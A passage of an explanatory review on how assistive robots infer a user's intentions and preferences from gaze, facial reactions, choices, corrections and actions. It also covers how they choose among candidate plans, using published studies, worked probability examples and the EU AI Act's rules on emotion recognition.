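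The fourth step takes some common sense. If a person looks at a glass of milk and then at a microwave, the robot has to open the microwave first, even though the person looked at it second. With Gemini Pro, the most accurate of five models, GAMMA inferred the right intention in 94% of 30 tabletop scenes in the laboratory and in 73% of 45 more varied scenes. The model chose from a list of possible actions in the first test and from ten instructions in the second, so both tests share the weakness of others that include the right answer among the options. Choosing a grip was harder, and the best combination of model and picture format found a suitable one 67% of the time.

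Six students then used GAMMA and a simpler system, a panel of virtual buttons that moved the arm for as long as the user looked at them. GAMMA took less than half as much of the users' time and felt less demanding, but four of the six preferred the panel. They liked having direct control, and the panel let them correct mistakes as they happened. All six were healthy. Someone who tires quickly might prefer GAMMA because it takes less effort, but the study didn't test this.

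*HEIR*, which combines gaze with speech, gives a better idea of how much gaze adds. Seventeen people wearing eye-tracking glasses made 1,836 requests in a staged home, and an operator steered the robot that carried out the requests. A vision-language model then had to locate the objects in each request.

| What the model received | Correct locations |
|---|---|
| The words of the request | 20.5% |
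| Words and the robot's camera view | 54.9% |
| Words, robot's view and the person's view | 71.1% |
| The same, assuming the person looked at the centre of the view | 71.4% |
| The same, with measured gaze | 77.7% |

Most of the improvement came from adding views of the scene, first the robot's and then the person's. Measured gaze added six to seven percentage points. Assuming that people look straight ahead added almost nothing, so the eye tracker supplied information that head direction did not. *HEIR* also tested whether a real robot could act on what it inferred. The whole system completed only 5 of 27 requests, because errors in perception, planning and movement accumulated.

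### Glances that mean nothing

Everyone looks at things they don't want, so a robot that treats every look as a request will make mistakes. Researchers call this the Midas touch problem, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold. Suppose Ana's eyes rest on an object for two seconds 60 times in a morning, and on three of those occasions she wants the robot to do something with the object. A robot that acted on every such look would be right 5% of the time.

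GAMMA's two-second rule filters out quick glances, but not long looks from daydreaming or reading the label on a jar. Its 94% accuracy is little evidence that it can tell such looks from instructions, because every look in the test scenes represented an instruction. Even in the short user study, one of the six participants kept looking at the robot, probably to check on it, which broke the program's assumption that a long look picks out an object for the task.

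Another solution is to let the person signal when their gaze is meant as input. *IntenBot* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a headset and a ring with a button. Touching the button starts a voice recording, and pressing it captures where the wearer is looking and pointing at that moment. A language model receives the words and a list of nearby objects, and is told to give the words priority over gaze and pointing. It suggests nine commands, and nothing happens until the wearer confirms one. The ring would suit Ana, who can press a button, but people who cannot move a thumb would need a different switch.

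People point loosely in everyday conversation, so the program has to allow for some error. In a first study with 12 people in a virtual home, Liu and colleagues got the best results by including objects up to 14 degrees from the line of gaze and 11 degrees from the line of the finger. At a distance of two metres, 14 degrees is about half a metre in every direction, enough to cover most of a breakfast table. The next version therefore gave priority to objects within 2.8 degrees of the gaze line, or about 10 centimetres at that distance, and treated the rest as less likely targets.

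In the first study, the nine suggestions included the right command 73.6% of the time, or 95.4% after the researchers corrected speech recognition errors and commands that the program had wrongly split in two. Twelve other people then used the complete system in their own language. When they could mix speech, gaze and pointing as they liked, they were about as accurate as with full spoken commands, used fewer words and found it less mentally demanding. Gaze and pointing without speech failed more often on the first attempt, but accuracy passed 90% after a second. The system was slow, taking about 15 seconds to produce its suggestions.

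Half of the participants in the first study said they looked or pointed after they finished speaking. A robot that considers only where Ana looks during her sentence could miss a later look that shows what she means. Gestures other than pointing are even harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues tried using a vision-language model, but left these gestures out because each answer took more than 40 seconds. A newer model might be fast enough.

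A third approach gives the user a smaller target to look at. Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven (2026), in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms*, attached small pictograms to objects, such as a "Drink" symbol on a cup. The user chooses both an object and a task by looking at the symbol rather than anywhere on the cup. This worked in about 97% of selections when the user and the robot's camera faced the same objects. But when the user turned to a different set of objects, 45 of 95 looks still sent the robot a selection, and all 45 were wrong. The only tester was a member of the research team and no robot moved, so the study is mainly useful for revealing that error.

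All three methods either count a look or ignore it. A robot can instead treat every look as uncertain evidence, as it does with words. After Ana said "get me the cup" and moved toward the medicine cupboard, the robot put the odds of tea to medicine at 4 to 9. Suppose she now looks at the tea cup. If the probability of that look is 0.6 when she wants tea and 0.2 when she wants her medicine, the look favours tea by 3 to 1 and raises the probability that she wants tea from 31% to 57%. If Ana often looks around the room while she talks, the probabilities of the look might be 0.4 and 0.3, and it would raise the probability of tea only to 37%. The robot would need to watch Ana for some time to learn which probabilities fit her.

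### Learning from reactions

The robot could also use Ana's facial expressions as feedback. If she frowns while it pours her milk, she has given it implicit feedback, a signal that isn't meant for the robot but that it can learn from. Her own next action, such as taking the jug away, can be implicit feedback too. This kind of feedback takes no effort from her, which matters for someone who tires easily.

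To learn what a frown means, a program needs examples of facial expressions paired with what the people thought. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, collected such examples by having seventeen people watch a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on its score, so the researchers could assume that viewers were pleased or displeased roughly in line with the points. The viewers knew that a camera was recording their reactions, but not that a program would learn from them.

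Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched the viewers' faces beside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, and ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. Their rankings had a mean rank correlation of 0.21 with the correct order, so on average they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The best judge scored 0.57, or about 78% of pairs, and was the only one clearly better than chance. So the faces contained information about the points, but most of the judges could use little of it.

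For the automatic version, software measured head movement and the activity of individual facial muscles in each video frame. A neural network used the measurements from just before and after an event to estimate how likely the event was to be worth 6, −1 or −5 points. It received no information about the game, so the researchers could try it on other tasks. It ranked the objects better than chance in new recordings of the same viewers. When ten new people watched, the taxi updated its estimates from their faces as it drove, and in nine of the ten sessions it scored better than a taxi that drove at random.

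Cui and colleagues then applied the network to the facial reactions of people watching a robot arm sort cans into a recycling bin. Its ranking of eight arm movements had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct ranking. This is encouraging for transfer between tasks, but the network had been trained partly on the same people's faces, and the ranking averaged the reactions of many viewers, while Ana's robot would have only hers. The viewers also had money at stake and nothing to do but watch, whereas Ana would be eating her breakfast.

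A later experiment measured preferences more directly. In *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences* (Candon, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 194 people played two online games of Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. The partner came over to help early in one game and finished its own side first in the other. A program predicted which partner each person preferred, if either. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.50 using the players' survey answers. Adding face and head movements raised the score to 0.56, and adding what had happened in the game raised it to 0.60. Weighted guessing scored 0.33.

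These gains are small, and some of the first one may be luck, because the researchers reported the best of many versions of each program and tried more versions with facial data than without. Adding facial data made one of the four types of program worse. The researchers also did not test facial data alone, so we can't tell from this experiment how well a robot would do without survey answers, which included how much the player liked the partner's behaviour.

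Reactions also change over the course of an interaction. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) contains recordings of 72 people playing six games with a small humanoid robot and of 40 people being photographed by a robot. The robot behaved the same way in the third and fourth games, coming over to help three times in each, but people's faces moved more on its first visit in the third game than on its last visit in the fourth. In the photography sessions, expressions faded slightly over the robot's 24 actions, although they grew a little stronger within each group of four actions leading up to a photo. The recordings don't show what people thought, and a robot that sees reactions fade can't easily tell why. If Ana frowns less at the end of an hour than at the start, she may have come to like what the robot does, or she may have stopped reacting to it.

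### When people show nothing

A robot that learns from faces depends on people showing their dislike, and many don't. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) asked 11 people to teach a small robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance, and programmed it to make a mistake. Three of the 11 hardly reacted, even to mistakes they reported afterwards. Another frowned, sighed, closed their eyes and looked away during one performance, then told the robot it had danced correctly.

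The strongest evidence comes from a Ghent University study, *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025). It used 240 conversations in which a robot explained recipes to 40 people. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made an irrelevant remark. After each reply to the robot, people pressed a button to report whether they thought it had made a mistake. This produced about 2,600 video clips labelled by the people in them, who reported a mistake in 27% of the clips.

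None of the programs they trained did better than chance. Given one clip with a mistake and one without, the best program scored the right clip higher 48% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The general design was not the problem, because the same kind of program reached 78% on short internet clips in which people looked either obviously confused or neutral.

People found the task just as hard. Seventeen raters watched 20 of the clips without sound and judged 56% of them correctly. Answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%, since only six clips contained one. On average, half of the raters spotted each mistake, and the raters agreed with one another no more than they would by chance. Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without letting the robot know.

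The laboratory setting may have made people less expressive. They could complain with the button, so they had less reason to frown, and the mistakes had no consequences for them. Earlier researchers did somewhat better, scoring up to 66% on the same measure, when a robot guided people through a Lego building task. EMPATHIC's viewers lost money when the taxi crashed, which may be why their faces revealed more. A care recipient might react strongly to hot soup on the chin and not at all to a cup on the wrong side of the plate. To follow someone's preferences, a robot needs to learn things like where they want the cup, but facial expressions probably reveal these preferences least.

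### Why a face is weak evidence of a preference

Cui and colleagues note that a smile could mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. The dance lesson shows how much this ambiguity can mislead a robot. The table gives the average number of times people made each expression per demonstration. The last column gives the probability of a mistake given each expression, treating the averages as probabilities and assuming that mistakes and correct dances were equally common.

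| Expression | Correct dance | Dance with a mistake | Probability of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 | 68% |
| Nod | 0.07 | 0.13 | 65% |
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 | 72% |
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

A smile was almost as strong a sign of a mistake as a frown. Some people may have found the mistake funny, and Hayes and colleagues suspect that a few smiled at the first mistake and frowned at later ones. The exact figures are unreliable because the study had only 11 people, and some of the faulty dances were longer, which gave people more time to make any expression. Even so, a robot that took every smile from these people as approval would have counted some mistakes as successes. The head shake was far more informative, perhaps because people use it deliberately to say no.

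Psychologists have found the same problem outside robotics. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues (2019), reviewed the research on whether people can read emotions from faces. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but how they express an emotion varies a great deal between cultures, situations and even people in the same situation. One expression can also go with several emotions, and someone who scowls may be angry or just concentrating.

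Reactions are also hard to match to their causes, because people sometimes react a second or two late, and sometimes before an event they can see coming. Suppose the robot closes a cupboard, passes behind Ana and puts down her cup, and then she frowns. She might dislike the noise, the close pass or the position of the cup, or she might have remembered that her daughter is late. Even if the robot knew that the frown was about the cup, it wouldn't know where she wanted the cup instead.

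People who need an assistive robot may have facial expressions that are especially hard to read. Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement (hypomimia), so a person can look bored or unhappy while enjoying a meal. A stroke can paralyse one side of the face, and both stroke and ALS can cause pseudobulbar affect, in which people laugh or cry without feeling amused or sad. Dementia can change how expressive a person is and make it unclear whether they are reacting to the robot at all. None of the face studies described above set out to test people with these conditions, so the reported accuracy may not hold for them. Gaze systems have a similar problem, since multiple sclerosis, for example, can cause involuntary eye movements that would make it hard to hold a steady gaze for two seconds.

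Reduced facial expression could lead a robot to conclude wrongly that a person is content. Suppose a robot assumes that people frown at half of the things they dislike and a tenth of the things they like, and it starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Ana dislikes a plan. If she doesn't frown, that probability falls to 36%, and after five occasions without a frown it falls to 5%. Now suppose Ana has Parkinson's disease and frowns at only 5% of what she dislikes and 1% of what she likes. One occasion without a frown should then lower the probability only to 49%, and five should lower it only to 45%. A robot using the general figures would still lower it to 5% after five occasions, so it would be almost certain that she liked a plan she may well dislike.

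It would therefore be safer for the robot to learn what each person's reactions mean, and to treat a blank face as almost no evidence until it has. Cui and colleagues expect their method to improve with training on a particular person, but that person would have to say what they thought at least some of the time. It is also better for the robot to treat a frown as a reason to slow down or check than as proof that it should change its plan.

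### EU rules on emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which a computer derives from physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face. The Act's preamble counts satisfaction and amusement as emotions, but not physical states such as pain or fatigue. Under the preamble, detecting an obvious smile, frown or head movement is also not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

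The definition would therefore probably exclude a robot that stops whenever Ana shakes her head, but it would cover one that infers from her face that she is dissatisfied. The definition also includes intentions, so it might cover a system like GAMMA if eye-tracking data count as biometric.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Ana's flat is also her carer's workplace, so a robot that inferred the carer's emotions there might break the ban, even if it could lawfully infer Ana's.

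Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally has had to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. A care agency would have to tell Ana, but her daughter probably would not have to if she had set the robot up privately, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use from the duties it places on users of AI systems.

The Act also lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, a company can sell a home robot that infers satisfaction from faces without meeting the Act's high-risk accuracy requirements, although EU privacy and product safety laws still apply.

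## Learning preferences from a person's choices, corrections and own actions

A robot that sees a frown can learn at most that something is wrong, not what the person would have liked instead. Ana gives it more information when she picks one of two plans, pushes its arm aside or pours the milk herself, because each time she prefers one option to the alternatives. The robot can interpret all three with the noisy-rational model, but only if it knows what the alternatives were and which features she cares about.

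### What one choice reveals

The breakfast example had only two hypotheses about Ana, patient and hurried, but a real system usually considers many possible sets of weights. Suppose the robot shows Ana two trajectories, which are complete records of how it would move over time. One follows the tray plan and the other follows the one-by-one plan, and she picks the one-by-one plan. If each minute lowers a plan's value to her by m points, each close pass by p and an open door by d, the tray plan is worth −4m − 2p − d and the one-by-one plan −8m. Someone who never made mistakes would pick the one-by-one plan only if 2p + d were greater than 4m, so her choice would rule out all weights that don't meet this condition.

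The noisy-rational model lowers the probability of those weights but doesn't rule them out. In the table, a close pass and an open door each carry a penalty of 1 point, β is 1, and the robot starts with five equally likely values for the penalty per minute.

| Cost of a minute | One-by-one reward minus tray reward | Chance she picks one-by-one | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
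| 0.25 | 2 | 88% | 20% | 35% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 73% | 20% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.00 | −1 | 27% | 20% | 11% |
| 1.25 | −2 | 12% | 20% | 5% |

The robot's average estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.55 points per minute. But if the robot doesn't know the other two weights either, the same choice could mean that Ana hates open doors. To find out, it would have to show her two plans that differ only in the doors.

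The higher β is, the more one choice should move the robot's estimate. When one plan is better by 1 point, a person picks it with probability 0.99995 at β = 10, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.62 at β = 0.5. Suppose the robot starts with equal odds that a plan is 1 point better or 1 point worse for Ana than the alternative. If she picks it, the odds that it is better rise to about 22,000 to 1 at β = 10, but only to 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and 1.6 to 1 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.5, she would have to make the same choice five times to raise the probability that the plan is better to 92%.

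### Ten comparisons with simulated users

In a 2024 table-setting simulation, Narcomey and colleagues tested how much a program could learn from ten such choices. Each simulated user had preferences about whether the cupboards should end up open or closed, how many of them the robot should operate, and the order in which it should do the parts of the job. For each choice, the user compared two trajectories and picked one or said they were equally good. A neural network trained on about 1.6 million sets of answers predicted all three preferences, which a planner could use as soft constraints.

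The table shows how often the prediction was right about all three. The network in the middle column learned from answers with a few errors (β = 10). The program in the last column picked at random among the preferences that fitted all ten answers.

| Reliability of the answers | Neural network | Program that assumes no errors |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 68% | 90% |
| β = 10 | 65% | 53% |
| β = 1 | 22% | 7% |
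| β = 0.5 | 17% | 6% |

A network trained on error-free answers did slightly better when there were no errors (72%) and slightly worse at β = 1 (17%). The program that assumes no errors did badly as soon as users made any, because a single wrong answer can make it rule out the user's true preferences. It dropped to 53% even at β = 10, where users almost never get a comparison wrong if the options differ by a full point. Many of the trajectories were probably almost equally good for the user, which made the answers easy to get wrong and not very informative.

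Narcomey and colleagues describe β = 1 as a typical noise level. If real users were like that, a robot that asked ten questions of this kind would get all three preferences right about 22% of the time. It could still be useful, because it would get each preference right about 60% of the time if the three were equally hard to learn and the errors were independent. But it shouldn't treat its best guess as certain after ten answers. The experiment included no real people. Its questions were also fixed in advance, and a robot that chose them to suit each user might need fewer.

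### Choosing comparisons that people can answer

A common way to choose questions is by information gain, the amount the answer is expected to reduce the robot's uncertainty. Suppose again that one plan is equally likely to be 1 point better or 1 point worse for Ana than another, with β = 1. Her answer would give only 0.16 of the 1 bit needed to remove all the robot's uncertainty, because she would often answer wrongly. If the plans differed by 4 points, her answer would give 0.87 bits. This method therefore favours options that people can easily tell apart.

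Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, point out a drawback. The most informative options are ones that the robot currently considers equally good. As its estimate of the person's weights improves, these options become equally mediocre for the person too, so the robot seems to learn nothing even while its estimate gets better. Another method, called CMA-ES, keeps searching near the options the person liked. Its suggestions improve, but they become so alike that people struggle to rank them. Dennler and colleagues combined the two methods in CMA-ES-IG. If a robot used it to learn how to hand Ana a cup, it would work like this:

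1. The program keeps a cloud of promising movements, centred on its current best guess. Each movement is a point whose coordinates are its features.
2. It draws many movements from the cloud, sorts them into three groups of similar ones and shows Ana the movement at the centre of each group. The three are therefore noticeably different.
3. Ana ranks them. The program treats her ranking as two choices, the best of three and then the better of the remaining two, and updates the probabilities of the weights.
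4. It moves the cloud towards the movements she ranked highly, so the next three should be better on average.

Dennler and colleagues first compared CMA-ES-IG with information gain on 100 simulated users, who each ranked four options 30 times. Information gain estimated the weights more accurately with four or eight features, but CMA-ES-IG was more accurate with 16 or 32. CMA-ES-IG also showed users better options throughout. With eight features, its options had an average reward of about 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with about zero for information gain. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG took 5 milliseconds to prepare a question, while information gain took 6 seconds.

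In four simulated tasks with four features each, information gain was again slightly more accurate than CMA-ES-IG. Dennler and colleagues report that CMA-ES-IG was never worse by more than 0.03, but their averages for choosing a robot's voice differ by 0.05 (0.80 and 0.85, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match).

Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 then used all three methods to teach a robot arm how to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and to teach a small social robot how to express emotions.

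People spent five minutes with each method and then rated statements such as "I find the robot easy to teach" from 0 to 8, according to an earlier paper on the same study, *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024).

| Average rating | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (0–8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
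| Robot adapted to me (0–8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Overall rank (0 worst, 2 best) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

All of CMA-ES-IG's advantages in the table were statistically significant except its lead over information gain in ease of use. The study measured how people felt about teaching the robot, but did not measure whether it ended up handing things over the way they wanted. Each handover lasted nine seconds, so people could rank at most 11 sets of three handovers in five minutes. Dennler and colleagues note that people with limited mobility might have to answer by gaze, voice or a breath-operated switch, which could make their rankings noisier. The study did not test any of these input methods.

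### Corrections, demonstrations and the off switch

Ana can also reveal her preferences without being asked, by pushing the arm while it moves, steering it through a task herself or switching it off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that the noisy-rational model covers all of these actions. The model can treat each action as a choice among everything the person could have done, and give each option the reward of the robot trajectory it stands for. A designer therefore has to specify the options and the trajectory each one stands for.

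| What Ana does | What she could have done instead | Trajectory it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two recordings | Pick the other | The recording she picked |
| Steers the arm through a task (a demonstration) | Steer it along any other path | The path she steered |
| Pushes the moving arm (a correction) | Push it differently | The old path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Switches the robot off | Leave it running | The path so far, then standing still |

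If Ana switches the robot off as it carries hot tea towards her, the robot can infer that standing still was better for her than what it was about to do. The robot can combine different kinds of signals by multiplying their probabilities, each with its own β. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative signal at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

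A robot can misinterpret a correction. In the method that *QuickLAP* (2025) builds on, the robot compares the corrected path with the original and shifts its weight on each feature, such as distance or duration, in the direction that the push changed it. Suppose Ana's push moves the path from 20 to 35 centimetres from her face and makes it a second longer. The robot then gives more weight to distance, but it also infers that she minds waiting less than it had assumed, which she didn't mean. *QuickLAP* combines pushes with speech, so she could add "not so close to my face".

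Jeon and colleagues warn that when a robot learns from a demonstration or a correction, it has to assume what the alternatives were, and a wrong assumption can lead it to the wrong weights. In a comparison, the robot knows both options because it showed them.

### Learning while the person works

Even corrections take effort, and someone who is busy making breakfast may not give many. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, developed a method called PIE that also learns from what the person does as part of the task. It assumes that the person's preferences apply to the whole collaboration, so the same weights, w, appear in two reward functions:

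robot's reward = progress towards the goal + γ × w·φ(robot's action)

person's reward = progress towards the goal + γ × w·φ(person's action)

The number γ sets how much preferences matter compared with progress. If Ana always puts cereal in the bowl before milk, the robot can infer that she cares about this order and bring the cereal first.

PIE also uses explicit feedback from an approval button and a disapproval button. Approval means the robot's action was probably better than its other options, and disapproval means one of the others was probably better. Suppose the robot could bring cereal, milk or a spoon, and it is unsure whether Ana wants cereal or milk first. The right item is worth 1 point, the others are worth nothing, and β is 1. If the robot brings milk and Ana presses the disapproval button, the odds for cereal rise to 1.9 to 1. If instead both are already on the table and she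 pours the cereal first, the odds rise to 2.7 to 1, and she doesn't have to give any explicit feedback.

Candon and colleagues tested PIE on a pizza-making task in which the robot passed ingredients to a person, who assembled them. Eight weights represented preferences about the order of ingredients and how many should be on the work surface at once. In each of 100 simulated collaborations, the partners made ten pizzas. The average distance between the estimated and true weights was 0.25 when the robot learned from button presses alone, 0.24 when it learned from the person's actions alone and 0.15 when it used both. The simulation was favourable because the simulated person pressed the correct button at every step and otherwise acted as the noisy-rational model predicts.

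Twenty-one people, most of them students, then each made three pizzas with a robot arm. They chose a preference from a set and practised with it, so the researchers knew which preference the robot should learn.

| Feedback used | Error in the weights | Robot actions that conflict with the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons and actions | 0.85 | 36% |
| Actions alone | 0.91 | 33% |
| Buttons alone | 1.01 | 47% |

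With real people, the advantage of combining feedback was only a trend (p = 0.07), and the researchers did not compare the three conditions directly. Actions alone led to the fewest conflicts. Errors were also much larger than in simulation, although the robot had only three pizzas to learn from, compared with ten in simulation. The results support using people's own actions as evidence, but they don't give reason to expect that adding buttons will help. The robot learned afterwards from recorded data, so the study doesn't show how people would react to a robot that adapted as they worked.

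PIE's main assumption may also fail in a care setting. Ana might pour her milk slowly because her arm is weak, yet want the robot to be quick. If the robot used the same set of weights for her actions and its own, it would learn to copy her slowness.

### When the robot lacks the right feature

All the methods above assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person cares about. Suppose Ana keeps her tablet near the edge of the table and doesn't want the robot to carry tea over it. The robot has features for speed, path length and distance from the table edge, but none for the tablet. When she pushes the arm away from the tablet, it also moves away from the edge, so the robot may learn to avoid edges instead. It would then carry tea over the tablet if she moved it to the middle of the table. More corrections can't fix this, because the robot's features limit which reward functions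 it can learn (*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, 2022).

One fix is for the robot to detect when its features don't explain a correction and ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL; Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person then guides the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong, such as right above the tablet, to a place where it is weak. A neural network learns a feature whose value falls along that path, and the robot adds it to its reward function. In tests with a real arm and a study in simulation, this took less data and worked better in new situations than learning the whole reward function from demonstrations. But when *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compared FERL with other methods, a simulated person gave ten of these lessons for each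 missing feature. Ana, who can't carry a tray, may not be able to guide a robot arm ten times.

A robot can also have the right feature but fail to recognise it in a new setting, for example when the tablet is on a stand instead of flat on the table. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) warn that a robot that learns a new feature each time this happens will accumulate features and find false patterns. Their method first checks whether the feature is missing or exists but doesn't generalise. If it is missing, the person teaches it. Otherwise, the program expands the data used to train it. They tested the method on a simulated arm with physical corrections from people.

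A feature the robot already has may measure the wrong thing. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot arm in a kitchen had to keep clear of a stove, but the program measured distance from the stove's centre. The robot's hand could therefore pass close to the stove's edge while the measured distance was still large.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that people change the scene instead of correcting the robot's movement. Their method, FERRET, replays the same robot movement while the person moves objects in a virtual scene until the movement is acceptable. If Ana drags a virtual tablet out of the way, the path length and distance from the table edge stay the same, so her correction must be about the tablet.

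In one test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but could ignore the cup beside it. No version of the program learned this from the robot's movements alone. With scene edits, the version that measured the hand's position relative to each object learned roughly the right area to avoid. Two versions that worked out these relations themselves marked too large an area. Those two versions did better in another test, where the robot had to avoid the laptop only when it carried an open cup. Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves and have not yet tested the method with users. Ana might find dragging a picture easier than pushing an arm, but she would first have to understand that she was meant to change the scene.

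### When the robot misjudges what the person can do

A robot can have all the right features and still learn the wrong preference if it misjudges how reliable the person is. In PIE's simulations, assuming the wrong β for the person's actions increased the error, especially when the true β was 1 but the robot assumed 10 and so mistook careless actions for signs of firm preferences. Candon and colleagues therefore estimated β for each real participant from a practice pizza before using it on the other three. They didn't report how much this helped. A single estimate may not stay accurate for someone like Ana, whose hand may be steadier in the morning than at night.

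Adjusting β doesn't help when the person couldn't have acted differently. Suppose Ana wants her bowls on the high shelf but leaves them on the counter because she can't reach it. The robot uses β = 1 and starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer either place by 1 point. If it assumes she could have used the shelf, then after five mornings of seeing the bowls on the counter, it will be more than 99% sure that she prefers the counter. It will then leave the bowls there, even though it could put them on the shelf for her. If it knows that she can't reach the shelf, it should stay at 50%, because the counter was her only option.

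*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a person who steers a robot arm to carry coffee but can't keep the cup upright. If the robot assumes the person could have made any movement, it concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee. The paper proves that, when a person always picks the best movement available to them, overestimating their abilities can make the robot certain of the wrong reward function, while underestimating those abilities can at worst leave the robot's beliefs unchanged.

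Suppose Ana's best attempt spills 75% of her tea, and the robot is unsure whether she wants to spill as little or as much as possible. Spilling a full cup scores −1 point under the first preference and +1 under the second, and β is 2. If the robot assumes she could also have spilled 0%, 25%, 50% or 100%, three such attempts make it 95% sure that she wants to spill as much as possible. If it assumes her only alternative was to spill everything, the same three attempts make it 82% sure that she wants to spill as little as possible.

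The robot can't wait to see everything Ana is able to do, because she is trying to do well and will rarely make the worse movements. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person could either tilt the cup or turn it over, and β is 5, the chance of seeing it turned over even once in 50 attempts is at most 29%. Their program instead generates alternatives that would have been at least as easy for the person, by adding small random errors to the person's movement, using fewer joystick commands, or making the commands change less. It then looks for a reward function under which the person's attempt was better than these alternatives.

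Ten students tested the method by steering an arm with a joystick that made three tasks difficult, including carrying coffee. The method estimated what they wanted more accurately than either a program that assumed they could do anything or one that considered only random errors. The students also rated it higher. But the difficulty came from the controls, not from a disability, and everyone was trying to do the task well. If Ana tilted the cup on purpose to pour off some tea, a robot using this method could treat her choice as a mistake and keep the cup upright.

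## Choosing among candidate plans

From speech, gaze, choices and corrections, an assistive robot gets a probability for each hypothesis about what the person wants, but it still has to carry out one plan. A standard way to pick it has three steps:

1. The robot generates candidate plans that would reach the goal.
2. It discards every plan that breaks a hard constraint.
3. It calculates the expected reward of each remaining plan and chooses the highest. The expected reward is the plan's reward under each hypothesis, multiplied by the probability of that hypothesis and added up.

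The first step limits the other two, because the robot can't choose a plan that it never generated. When the robot knows little about the person, generating plans that differ as much as possible helps. For example, ten versions of the same quick route won't suit someone who wants the robot to keep its distance.

### Ranking three breakfast plans

Suppose the robot thinks that Ana cares mostly about speed with probability 0.6, and mostly about keeping the robot away from her body with probability 0.4. Three plans remain after the second step, with these invented scores:

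| Plan | Reward if she cares about speed | Reward if she cares about distance | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full tray, straight past her chair | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| B: one item at a time, far side of the table | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| C: full tray, wide route around her | 7 | 5 | 6.2 |

Plan C has the highest average score, 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2, although it is not the best plan under either hypothesis. A robot that considered only the likelier hypothesis would pick plan A, which is ideal for someone in a hurry. It would be right 60% of the time, but plan A does so badly in the other 40% that its average is only 2.

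Plan C is the best choice as long as the probability that Ana cares mostly about speed is between 50% and about 83%, so the robot doesn't need exact probabilities to choose. Plan B is better below that range, and plan A is better above it.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the robot can also average the weights over all the hypotheses and score each plan once with the averages. This gives the same ranking as scoring each plan under every hypothesis and averaging the scores, but it takes less computation, which makes it practical to compare thousands of plans.

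The method assumes that a point is worth the same under both hypotheses. Doubling every score in the column for the hypothesis that Ana cares about distance wouldn't change which plans she prefers if that hypothesis is true, but plan B would then beat plan C by 8.8 to 8.2. Her past choices can't fully determine the scale of the scores, because they don't separate it from β. A designer who assumes the same β under both hypotheses is therefore also deciding how to compare scores between them.

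### Cautious rules

A more cautious robot could choose the plan whose worst possible score is highest, a rule known as maximin. The worst scores are −10 for plan A, 4 for plan B and 5 for plan C, so this robot would also choose plan C.

The two methods can choose different plans because maximin ignores probabilities. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Ana has a migraine and can't bear the rattle of a full tray, in which case plans A and C would score −20 and plan B would score 3. A robot using maximin would switch to plan B, while one using expected reward would still choose plan C, by 5.9 to 5.6. With a long enough list of hypotheses, almost any plan will score very badly under some unlikely one, and a robot using maximin would choose how to serve Ana's breakfast every day based on that unlikely case.

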